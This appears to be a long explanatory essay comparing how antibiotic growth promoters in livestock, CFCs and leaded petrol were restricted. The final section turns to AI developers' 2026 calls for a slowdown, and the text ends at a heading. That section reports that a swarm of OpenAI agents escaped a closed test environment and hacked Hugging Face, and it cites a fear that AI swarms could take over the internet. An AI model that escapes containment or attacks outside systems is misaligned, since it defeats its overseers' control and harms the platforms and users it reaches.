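Researchers noticed resistant bacteria in treated animals as early as the 1950s, as *Dose Imprecision and Resistance* recounts. After an epidemic of resistant salmonella between 1963 and 1965, the British government appointed a committee under the biologist Michael Swann. In 1969 the committee recommended using only growth promoters with little or no value as medicines. It judged penicillin and the tetracyclines unsuitable, and in the early 1970s Britain banned them as growth promoters. But vets could still prescribe them, and *Toxic confusion*, a history of antibiotic rules in West Germany, concludes that the British reforms reduced neither antibiotic use nor resistance.

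Sweden's farmers' federation asked for a ban on all growth promoters in 1984, when practically all Swedish feed for pigs and broilers (chickens raised for meat) contained them, according to *Successful Prevention of Antimicrobial Resistance in Animals*. The ban took effect in 1986. Producers who would lose out to rivals by giving up growth promoters alone might well ask for a rule that binds them all, and a national ban covered most of their rivals because Sweden protected its farmers from imports until it joined the EU in 1995. But the federation was also responding to critics who said consumers did not want farming to depend on routine antibiotics, so it may simply have been protecting the industry's reputation.

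The EU banned avoparcin in 1997, several other growth promoters in 1999 and the rest from 2006.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves animal drugs, had allowed antibiotics in feed since 1951. In the early 1970s, an FDA task force warned that long-term use might threaten human health. In 1977 the agency proposed to ban low doses of penicillin and tetracyclines in feed, but Congress told it to wait for more research. The National Academy of Sciences reported in 1980 that the available data could neither prove nor disprove a danger to people and that a definitive study might not be possible, so anyone who insisted on proof could delay a decision indefinitely.

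In 2010 the FDA's second-in-command told Congress that using medically important antibiotics to speed growth did not serve public health. An official of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) testified that there was "unequivocal and compelling evidence" that antibiotic use in animals harmed people. Yet in 2011 the FDA withdrew its 1977 proposal and said it would rely on voluntary action by the industry. It had some reason to avoid formal proceedings, which had taken about five years to withdraw a single poultry drug, enrofloxacin. Environmental groups sued to make the FDA complete the process it had begun in 1977. They won in 2012 but lost on appeal in 2014.

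In 2013 the FDA asked drug makers to remove growth promotion from the approved uses of medically important antibiotics. All 26 companies had agreed by June 2014, and the change took effect in January 2017. The drug makers could have refused, but once they took growth promotion off the label, farmers could not legally put the drug in feed for that purpose. The FDA therefore needed the consent of 26 companies instead of tens of thousands of farms, which fits Olson's view that small groups cooperate more easily. The companies also gave up little, because they could keep selling many of the same drugs for disease prevention.

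### What a farmer loses by stopping

One study cited by Sneeringer and colleagues estimated that using antibiotics for growth promotion gained farms $0.75 per pig in 2013 prices, or about 9% of what a typical farm earned from fattening pigs. At that rate, a farm that sells 5,000 pigs a year gives up $3,750 a year if it stops while its competitors continue.

Sneeringer and colleagues estimated that growth promoters raise a farm's productivity by 1–3%, although the data were also consistent with no effect. They used this range in a model of the US meat market to estimate what would happen if every farm stopped using growth promoters. Because farms would produce slightly less, the wholesale price would rise by 0.77% for pork and 0.73% for chicken. If shops raised prices by the same percentage, $10 worth of pork would cost about 8 cents more.

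The table applies these results to pork farms with sales of $1 million a year. It uses 2%, the middle of the range, as the output lost by a farm that stops alone.

| | One user stops alone | All users stop |
|---|---|---|
| Change in sales, farm that used growth promoters | −$20,000 | −$7,700 |
| Change in sales, farm that never used them | about 0 | +$2,800 |

So more than half of what a farm loses by stopping alone comes from its rivals continuing to use the drugs. A general ban would raise the price of pork, but not enough to make up for the whole loss, so farms that now use the drugs would still be worse off. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which all the players would be better off if they all cooperated. Farms that never used the drugs would gain, and so would the industry as a whole, with total pork revenue rising by 0.29%. Consumers would pay for this through higher prices,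 though the model leaves out any benefit to their health.

### Competition, habit, housing and lobbying

A gain of 1–3% can still matter to a farm with thin margins. The first farms to use a growth promoter earn extra profit, but as others follow, production rises and prices tend to fall until that profit is gone. If one farm then stops using it while the others continue, its costs rise and it still has to sell at the lower price.

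However, many farms did without growth promoters and stayed in business. In 2011, 48% of American broiler chickens came from farms that gave antibiotics only to treat disease. In 2009, at least 38% of pigs in the final stage of fattening received no antibiotics for growth. Chicken farmers who limited antibiotics in this way relied more on hygiene. Their costs were about 2% higher, but the meat companies paid them about 2% more.

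The drugs had also become less useful. In experiments before 1980, antibiotics made young pigs grow about 16% faster. Later experiments found gains of 5–9% in young pigs, and one found no gain in older pigs, probably because modern barns were cleaner. Competitive pressure to use growth promoters must therefore have been stronger in the 1970s than in the 2000s, when some farms may have kept using them out of habit.

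Many farmers did not choose whether to use antibiotics. In much of the US meat industry, large companies called integrators supply the feed and decide what goes into it. Sneeringer (2015) reports in *Restrictions on Antibiotic Use for Production Purposes in U.S. Livestock Industries* that about a third of broiler farmers did not know whether their birds received antibiotics when they were not sick. A few large companies could have agreed on a change more easily than thousands of farmers.

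Crowded housing better explains why farmers kept using antibiotics to prevent disease. The drugs let them keep more animals in the same space, so a farmer who gives them up may also need more room, better ventilation or later weaning. Nunan (2026) writes in *Is Europe losing its focus on reducing farm antibiotic use?* that after the EU ban, many European countries simply switched from using antibiotics for growth promotion to using them for prevention. Nunan, who campaigns against antibiotic overuse, says this was to be expected because the animals' living conditions had hardly changed. Competition matters here too, since a farmer who gives animals more space has higher costs than rivals who do not. Competition probably did more to keep the barns crowded than to keep growth promoters in the feed.

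Politics explains better than competition why Sweden acted 31 years before the United States, because farmers in both countries worked under market pressure. Farm and drug companies lobbied Congress against the 1977 proposal, and Congress delayed the FDA. People who might one day catch a resistant infection had no comparable lobby. Real doubt also played a part, since the National Academy's experts could not say how many people the practice harmed.

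### Denmark, the Netherlands and the United States

Denmark limited the profit vets could make from selling antibiotics and banned avoparcin in 1995. Its cattle and chicken industries voluntarily gave up all growth promoters in 1998, and its pig industry followed by the end of 1999, more than six years before the EU ban. Danish farmers had long worked through cooperatives, which made a joint decision easier.

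At first the change harmed young pigs. Those just separated from their mothers grew 5% more slowly, and their death rate rose by 0.7 percentage points. On 120 sampled farms, the antibiotics given to them for other purposes rose from 0.8 to 1.5 daily doses per pig per month and stayed there for at least a year. In older pigs, use doubled but returned to its earlier level within a year. Danish chickens did not die more often, and they needed only 0.016 pounds more feed per pound of body weight.

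Frank Aarestrup and colleagues (2010) found that Danish farms' antibiotic use per kilogram of pig produced fell by about half between 1992 and 2008, while the number of pigs rose by nearly half. Denmark exports most of its pork, so for several years its farmers competed against foreign rivals who could still use growth promoters. Their success is strong evidence that farmers did not need the drugs to compete.

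In 2010 the Danish government introduced the "Yellow Card", a warning to any pig farm whose antibiotic use per animal exceeds a set limit. A farm that does not reduce its use has to pay for extra inspections and may eventually have to keep fewer pigs.

*Antibiotic Use in European Pig Production* notes that in the Netherlands, by contrast, vets prescribed more antibiotics after the growth-promoter ban. Dutch farms were among the heaviest users in Europe, and Dutch doctors had found MRSA, a resistant bacterium that causes serious infections, in pigs and the people who kept them. The government then demanded that total antibiotic use, whatever the purpose, fall 20% from its 2009 level by 2011 and 50% by 2013.

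Dutch farms now have to record every course of antibiotics and work with a single vet. An independent authority compares each farm with others of the same type, and each vet with other vets. Those with unusually high use have to reduce it. Antibiotic sales fell by more than half within four years, and by 2022 they were 77% below their 2009 level. Economists at Wageningen University found that, on average, Dutch pig and broiler farms did not produce or earn less as a result.

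American sales of medically important antibiotics fell by a third between 2016 and 2017, when the label change took effect, while US pork and chicken production kept growing. But sales then stayed level for years. The United States has no national target for reducing use. The FDA collects data on drug makers' sales but not on each farm's use, so it cannot warn the heaviest users the way Danish and Dutch authorities do.

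Canada's experience also suggests that rules on labels and prescriptions achieve little by themselves. Researchers found no link between Canada's 2018 policy changes and an 11% drop in antibiotic sales, according to *Policy changes in Canada had little effect on sales of antibiotics*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.

More than 100 American feed antibiotics still have at least one approved use with no time limit. In February 2026 the FDA recommended that drug makers voluntarily add limits, which it expects to take them about three years. CIDRAP's *Petition urges FDA to end routine antibiotic use on farms* reported that 65 groups asked the agency in June to end the use of medically important antibiotics in feed and water when no illness has been diagnosed. The FDA had not replied by October 21, according to Farm Forward.

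### Sales are rising again

The FDA reported that US sales of medically important antibiotics for farm animals rose by 16% in 2024 but remained 27% below their 2015 peak. Farm Forward calculated that between 2016 and 2024, sales per kilogram of animal fell by 55% for chickens, 17% for cattle and 13% for pigs, but rose by 14% for turkeys, to a record high.

The turkey industry blames its antibiotic use on a skin disease and on bacterial infections that follow a respiratory virus. Farm Forward answers that British farms have had the same virus since the 1980s and still cut antibiotic use in turkeys by 82% between 2014 and 2024. It attributes the difference to breeding and housing. The British figures show that turkey farms can use far fewer antibiotics even when the virus is present, but they do not show which change made the reduction possible.

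Sales have also risen in Europe, after falling by about half over 12 years of monitoring. In 2024, EU sales for food-producing animals rose by 5.1% while the total weight of livestock stayed about the same, according to *New data released on sales of veterinary antimicrobials* from UEVP, a European vets' association. The rise could be temporary, since stockpiling and disease outbreaks also affect sales. But the European Medicines Agency's *New report provides first EU-level analysis of antimicrobial use by animal species* (2026), published in December, also points to a recent increase. In Britain, sales rose slightly in the latest figures but remain 56% below their 2014 level (FarmingUK's *Animal antibiotic sales remain 56% below 2014 levels despite slight rise* (2026)).

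### Company pledges

Large buyers can change what competition rewards. In 2003 McDonald's said its direct suppliers would stop using medically important antibiotics to promote growth. In the 2010s several American chicken companies and restaurant chains went further and promised "no antibiotics ever", a standard under which a company can treat sick birds but has to sell them under another label. By 2019 about half of the country's broilers came from farms that met this standard. A supplier that kept using antibiotics risked losing customers, and US sales of the drugs began to fall before the FDA's label change took effect.

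Some of these companies have since relaxed their antibiotic rules. Tyson Foods, the largest US chicken producer, dropped the "no antibiotics ever" standard for its branded chicken in 2023. Chick-fil-A, a chicken restaurant chain, dropped its own in 2024, saying it was concerned about finding enough chicken of the quality it wanted. The café chain Panera loosened its rules for pork and turkey the same year. Tyson and Chick-fil-A now promise only to avoid antibiotics important to human medicine. This lets their suppliers use ionophores, drugs that control a common gut parasite in chickens and that doctors do not prescribe to people.

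The change at Tyson and Chick-fil-A probably adds little risk for people, and it may spare some birds from disease. But it shows that a company can drop a voluntary pledge when it becomes inconvenient, as the banks did with their net-zero pledges. Companies have also promised much less for beef and pork than for chicken, although cattle and pigs receive more than 80% of the medically important antibiotics sold for American livestock. McDonald's said in 2018 that by the end of 2020 it would set targets for reducing antibiotics in its beef, but it missed that deadline.

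### How much of the harm comes from farms

In a 2024 Lancet paper, the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project published the most widely cited global estimate of deaths from resistance. It estimated that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played some part in 4.71 million. The first number includes people who would have lived if the same infection had responded to drugs. The second also includes people who died with a resistant infection and might have died of it anyway. The project forecast that direct deaths would reach 1.91 million a year by 2050.

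These estimates do not show how many of the infections began on farms. Much of the resistance that kills people develops in hospitals and through doctors' prescriptions. American farmers never had approval to use avoparcin, for example, yet vancomycin-resistant bacteria spread widely in American hospitals, where doctors used vancomycin heavily. Sneeringer and colleagues concluded in 2015 that nobody knew how much farm use contributes to human illness, or therefore how much restricting it would help.

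There is better evidence that cutting farm use reduces resistance on farms. Karen Tang and colleagues (2017) combined dozens of studies and found that where farms restricted antibiotics, the share of resistant bacteria in animals was typically 10–15 percentage points lower. The few studies of people also found less resistance, but mostly among those who worked with animals. *Public and animal health benefit from record low sales of veterinary antibiotics*, a British government release on WiredGov, also reports a strong link between lower use and lower resistance in animals. Using antibiotics to promote growth brought farmers so little that even a small risk to people was a good reason to stop it. Ending preventive use costs more, so that decision depends more on the size of the risk.

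Governments have not agreed on a global limit on antibiotic use in farm animals. A draft of the UN's 2024 declaration on resistance called for a cut of at least 30% in antimicrobial use in farming and food production by 2030. In the final text, approved that September, the General Assembly's members agreed only to try to reduce it "meaningfully". They kept a target of 10% fewer deaths associated with resistance by 2030.

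Farms worldwide may use more antibiotics as people eat more meat. Alejandro Acosta of the UN Food and Agriculture Organization and colleagues (2025) projected that use in livestock would grow by about 30% between 2019 and 2040, to roughly 143,500 tonnes a year, if current trends continue. They estimated that healthier and more productive animals could cut the 2040 figure by as much as 57%. More encouragingly, the World Organisation for Animal Health reported that global use fell by 5% between 2020 and 2022, but about a fifth of the countries that report to it still use antibiotics to promote growth.

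## Ozone-depleting chemicals and leaded petrol, two harms that were ended

Governments have almost ended two harms that once seemed as entrenched as the use of antibiotics in farming, which they never agreed to limit globally. By 2010 they had stopped nearly all production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol (gasoline) for cars. Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, developed both products in the 1920s.

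| | CFCs | Leaded petrol |
|---|---|---|
| First warning of harm to the public | 1974 | 1922 |
| A US official body recognizes the harm | 1976 | 1973 |
| General ban in the United States | 1996 | 1996 |
| Worldwide end, with a few exemptions | 2010 | 2021 |
| Years from first warning to worldwide end | 36 | 99 |

### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, spray cans and foam because the gases are stable and hardly toxic. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that this stability was dangerous. Nothing near the ground breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

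Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction leaves the chlorine atom unchanged, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone blocks ultraviolet light, and people exposed to more of that light get more skin cancer and cataracts.

DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, said the hypothesis was unproven. In 1975 it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if reputable evidence showed that CFCs endangered health by depleting ozone. The pledge was voluntary, and DuPont would judge when the evidence was good enough.

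The US National Academy of Sciences largely supported Molina and Rowland in 1976, and the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans from 1978. The ban cost little because companies could switch to pump sprays. When the EPA proposed in 1980 to freeze other uses, CFC producers and their customers formed a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which argued that US-only limits would shift business to foreign firms. DuPont wound down most of its research on substitutes around this time.

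In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay, Antarctica, had fallen by more than a third since the 1970s. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, an American industry group, announced that it would accept a worldwide limit on the growth of CFC production, although nobody had yet shown that CFCs had caused the hole. It had fought an earlier rule that would have bound only American firms, which suggests that fear of foreign competitors had been a real part of its resistance. But by then American companies also expected new rules at home, and a mild global limit was better for them than a strict national one.

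In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. It required rich countries to halve their production and consumption of CFCs by 1998.

DuPont still opposed a complete ban. On March 4, 1988, its chairman, Richard Heckert, told three US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Eleven days later a panel of scientists led by NASA reported that ozone had also thinned over the Northern Hemisphere, and it attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs. On March 24 DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

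DuPont thus kept its pledge 13 years after making it, when doing so had become much cheaper. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, and the treaty already required its main rivals to cut production. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, adds that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to make the replacements, so the treaty opened a new market for them as it closed the old one. DuPont could afford to act because of the treaty and the prospect of selling substitutes, and the new evidence seems to explain why it acted that month.

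### Why staying out became costly

Barrett argues that the treaty succeeded largely because its members agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them such as refrigerators, with countries outside it. Staying out therefore meant losing more trade as more countries joined.

Suppose ten equal countries trade with one another, and a treaty requires its members to give up CFCs. Doing so leaves each member 3 worse off, after counting the benefit from its own cuts. Whenever one country is in the treaty and another is out, each loses trade worth 1. If five of the other nine have joined, a country loses 5 by staying out and 7 by joining (3 from giving up CFCs and 4 from lost trade with the remaining outsiders), so it stays out. If seven have joined, it loses 7 by staying out and only 5 by joining. From then on, every country does better to join. Once all ten are in, a country that leaves saves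 3 but loses trade worth 9.

The difficulty is getting enough countries to join at the start. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least 11 countries accounting for two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, so the first members did not risk giving up CFCs alone.

Threats to restrict trade often fail because the country that carries them out also loses business. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol's threat was credible because, without the restrictions, CFC production would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone the members' own cuts. The EU's carbon border charge addresses the same problem, but it taxes imports instead of banning them. The protocol's members had also planned to consider banning goods that were made with CFCs but no longer contained them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Experts judged this impractical. According to Barrett, the members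 never had to impose the restrictions they did adopt.

The treaty also limits consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. A country therefore cannot meet this limit by closing its CFC factories and importing the same amount instead.

Poorer countries got ten extra years to meet the limits, and from 1990 rich countries covered their compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund. Rich countries had put in $2.27 billion by July 2007. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had refused to join without such money. South Korea, which exported refrigerators and cars, also joined in 1992. Because the payments began just as the trade restrictions were about to apply, nobody can say exactly how much each influenced countries to join.

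Members can also vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the new limits then bind every member without further ratification. In 1990 they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline for rich countries up to 1996. No country has used the treaty's withdrawal clause, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), whereas the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice.

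Barrett acknowledges that the circumstances were unusually favorable, since ozone depletion harms every country and the cost of preventing it was modest. In 2007, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cited EPA estimates that the United States would gain nearly $1.4 trillion by cutting CFCs even if no other country did, mostly through fewer deaths from skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. If those figures were roughly right, the American government was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The treaty still had to solve the problem for companies facing foreign rivals and for poorer countries, where people with darker skin faced less risk of skin cancer and governments had more urgent uses for money.

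### Whether the substitutes for CFCs came first

Cheap substitutes explain only part of the treaty's success, although they are often given as the reason for it. Companies already had them for spray cans. In other uses, companies could cut their need for new CFCs by recycling them and fixing leaks, and these measures account for much of the early decline. Replacing CFCs in refrigeration and air conditioning was harder. A 1983 study estimated that just holding CFC production at its 1980 level would raise prices by 500–1,000%, depending on the chemical.

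Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tested whether the substitutes came before or after the rules. She listed 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted the US patents and scientific articles that mentioned them each year. The counts were low and flat until 1987 and then climbed steeply. She compared them with counts for other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone, to allow for a general rise in chemical research. By this comparison, the treaty increased patents mentioning the substitutes by about 400% and articles by about 500%. A second method, which weights the other chemicals to build a closer comparison group, gave increases of 135% and 180%.

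Patents rose gradually over several years after countries signed the treaty. Dugoua argues that companies would have rushed to file them right away if they had made their discoveries earlier and kept them secret until the treaty created a market. Chemists had known of most of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to find out whether they were toxic and how to redesign equipment to use them.

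The timing weakens this test. Scientists firmly blamed CFCs for the ozone hole six months after governments signed the treaty, and that finding would have encouraged research on substitutes even without the treaty. Dugoua found a similar rise in patents for molecules that consumers never encounter, so public pressure on brands probably was not the cause. But the finding about CFCs also made companies expect stricter rules, and patent counts cannot separate the effect of that expectation from the effect of the 1987 treaty.

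In 1987, governments knew the first cuts would be cheap but only hoped the rest would be. They set a target that industry thought it could meet, and tightened it as the substitutes improved. Some of those substitutes, the hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce them too.

### Illegal CFC-11 and the state of the ozone layer

Enforcement faced a serious test in 2018, when Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere, a gas once common in insulating foam, was falling more slowly than it should have been. They calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so somebody was making it illegally.

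The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then spoke to foam manufacturers in China, who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40–60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China's government inspected foam makers and shut down illegal production. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about their 2008–2012 level.

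The violation went unnoticed for about six years and largely ended within two years of its discovery. Scientists found it by measuring the air, not through the reports governments file on their own production. They could locate much of the source only because two monitoring stations happened to be downwind. Much of the world has no such stations. In November 2026 the treaty's members failed to agree on how to add more, or on measures against illegal trade, according to the Ozone Secretariat. They also have yet to explain why the air contains more HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, than countries' reports imply.

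The members of the Montreal Protocol have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades.

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the smallest in recent decades, and at its worst it was missing over 25% less ozone than the 1990–2010 average (World Meteorological Organization, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. The US ocean and weather agency, NOAA (2026), attributes its size to an unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica and estimates that it would have been 1–2 million square miles larger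 with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000. NOAA still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century.

An exemption in the treaty could delay the ozone layer's recovery. It lets factories keep using ozone-depleting chemicals as raw material for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) found that emissions are much higher than negotiators assumed. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with space debris, could set back recovery by up to a decade.

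### Fifty years of leaded petrol

Low-grade fuel can ignite too early in a car engine and make it "knock", which wastes power and can damage the engine. In December 1921 Midgley discovered that adding a little tetraethyl lead to the fuel prevents knocking. William Mansfield Clark of the US Public Health Service warned in October 1922 that lead dust from exhaust could become a serious menace to health along busy roads, four months before leaded petrol went on sale.

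In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after making the lead additive for petrol at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. New York City and several other places banned leaded petrol, and the Ethyl Corporation, a joint venture of General Motors and Standard Oil that sold it, suspended sales in 1925. At a conference that May, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that lead would poison the public so gradually that leaded petrol would be everywhere before anyone noticed. A government committee spent about seven months studying 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers. In January 1926 it found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that harm might take longer to appear and urged the government to keep investigating.

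The government left most of that research to the industry. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical adviser, was the leading American authority on lead for the next four decades. His laboratory at the University of Cincinnati depended on money from Ethyl, General Motors and DuPont. Kehoe argued that everyone naturally carries some lead and that, below a certain level, the body gets rid of it safely. He demanded proof of harm before any restriction, and few other people had the money to look for it.

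The geochemist Clair Patterson challenged Kehoe from outside the field. Patterson had used lead isotopes to calculate the age of the Earth, and found that lead from the surroundings contaminated nearly every sample. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. Kehoe had mistaken typical lead levels for natural ones, because the people he used for comparison had absorbed industrial lead too. Patterson soon lost his funding from the American Petroleum Institute. He and his colleagues later measured lead in layers of Greenland snow and found that it rose most steeply after about 1940.

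Competition explains only part of this delay. Ethyl's patents protected it from rivals until the 1940s, so it could not argue that a competitor would sell the additive if it stopped. Refiners competed to sell fuel that prevented knocking, and adding lead was the cheapest way to make it. Yet one large refiner, Amoco, sold a lead-free premium petrol on the East Coast for decades. Refiners could have competed on safety, but in 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered one of them to stop telling customers that leaded petrol was dangerous.

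### Lead rights and the last countries

The first large reduction in leaded petrol in the United States came mainly from efforts to control other pollutants. To meet the limits in the Clean Air Act of 1970, carmakers installed catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the EPA required large filling stations to sell unleaded petrol from July 1974. General Motors, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, now needed lead-free fuel for its new cars. In 1973 the EPA also concluded that lead from exhaust endangered health and ordered refiners to use less. Ethyl sued, and lost in 1976.

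From 1982 refiners could meet the limit by trading the right to use lead. Suppose two refineries each make 100 million gallons of leaded petrol in a quarter, and the limit is 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, so each may use 110 million grams. If one is modern and needs only 80 million, it can sell the right to use the other 30 million to the older one, which gets more time to replace its equipment. Their combined total stays at 220 million grams. Trading let a refiner that used less lead earn money from its rivals, instead of only bearing higher costs than they did.

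The EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams in July 1985 and to 0.1 grams in January 1986, and let refiners save unused rights until the end of 1987. It estimated that the last reductions would cost about $600 million in 1986, or roughly half a cent per gallon of petrol sold. The expected savings on car maintenance alone were greater.

Substitutes for lead had not always been so cheap. In the 1920s refiners could have prevented knocking with alcohol, which Midgley himself had tested, but they would have needed to add far more of it than lead. By the 1970s they had developed better ways to make high-grade petrol from crude oil, mostly for commercial reasons. Regulation had created some of the substitutes for CFCs, but for lead it spread substitutes that already existed. Suzi Kerr and Richard Newell found in 2003 that refineries installed the equipment faster as the limits tightened, and that trading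 led those with the lowest costs to install it first.

Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by 78%, partly because the use of leaded petrol declined and partly because manufacturers stopped using lead solder in food cans. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996.

Other countries took much longer. In 2002, when UNEP began a campaign against leaded petrol, 117 countries still sold it. Most of sub-Saharan Africa stopped by 2006, and Algeria used up its last supplies in July 2021. UNEP estimates that the worldwide phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year.

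Commercial rivalry had little to do with these last delays, because many of the remaining countries relied on a single state-owned refinery that needed new equipment. Innospec, which sold them the lead additive and was by 2010 the main remaining producer, pleaded guilty that year in American and British courts to bribing officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep sales of leaded fuel going. Many small propeller planes still burn leaded fuel, and the US government and the aviation industry aim to replace it by the end of 2030.

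## AI developers' calls for a slowdown

DuPont took 13 years to keep its promise to stop making CFCs, and by then a treaty bound its main rivals. On September 12, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI company xAI, agreed that the AI industry should slow down. All four are frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models.

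Several people who lead AI companies publicly acknowledged the danger in 2023. In March, Elon Musk signed an open letter that asked developers to pause the training of more powerful models for six months, and in July he launched xAI. In May, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. All four went on building stronger models. The catastrophe they warned about remains a risk, whereas leaded petrol was already poisoning people while its makers sold it.

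### What Amodei promised and what he asked for

In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody was hurt. In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

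Days later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it increasingly helped to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). He also feared that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei wrote that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers. He thought an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, the three-year delay was partly due to researchers not knowing how to use the time, so competition explains less of it than it otherwise would.

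He proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Under that step, Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, so they could check its safety practices and report incidents. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," he wrote. The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support, an obstacle Charles Prince had also described at Citigroup. The third step was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

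In September, Anthropic promised to let outsiders watch its work but did not promise to slow it down. Amodei listed serious economic disruption among AI's risks, but none of the three steps directly addresses AI replacing workers.

His rivals responded within nine hours (Berkowitz, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, 2026). Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that the companies needed to pace the frontier, and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman went further, saying that OpenAI would also admit evaluators and that it did not have to wait for a law or an antitrust exemption before working on safety (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026).

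Amodei pointed to banking as a precedent for evaluators who work inside a company, but the precedent is mixed. Federal supervisors worked inside Citigroup before 2008, and the bank still lost tens of billions of dollars on mortgage securities.

### Why a company might not slow down alone

Connor Martin, a former US Treasury official, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a kind of prisoner's dilemma. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he writes that neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

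Strictly speaking, a company that would slow down if it could trust its rivals is not in a prisoner's dilemma, where continuing pays whatever the rivals do. Suppose two equally able developers race to build a very powerful system. A careful developer that wins has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a hasty one has a 20% chance. A hasty developer always beats a careful one, and two of the same kind have equal chances of winning. Each developer values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. If it thinks well of its rival, it values the rival's safe victory at 0.9, and if it thinks badly of the rival, at 0.5. When both are careful and think well of each other, each can expect

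0.95 × (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9) = 0.90

| What a developer can expect | If it trusts its rival | If it distrusts its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| It hurries and the rival is careful | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| It is careful and the rival hurries | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Both hurry | 0.76 | 0.60 |

Developers that trust each other have no reason to hurry unless they expect others to hurry, so evaluators who can confirm that everyone is being careful may be enough. Developers that distrust each other gain by hurrying whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all were careful, so they need penalties as well as inspections. American companies may trust one another enough for evaluators to work, but still think a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American rival's. In that case, evaluators could end the race among American companies but not the race with China.

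*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a fuller model in which teams differ in ability and choose how much safety to give up for speed. Hostility between teams increases the danger, and having more teams can too. The danger also grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind has a strong reason to cut corners on safety. Evaluators who publicize how the teams compare could therefore do some harm. Newer research at the University of Chicago supports the general worry, according to the Harris School of Public Policy's *Competition Can Make the Race for Artificial General Intelligence Less Safe*. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.

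A theoretical model can show that a race might make companies careless, but showing that it did requires evidence about their actual decisions. The best such evidence is in the companies' safety policies.

### Safety policies that depend on rivals

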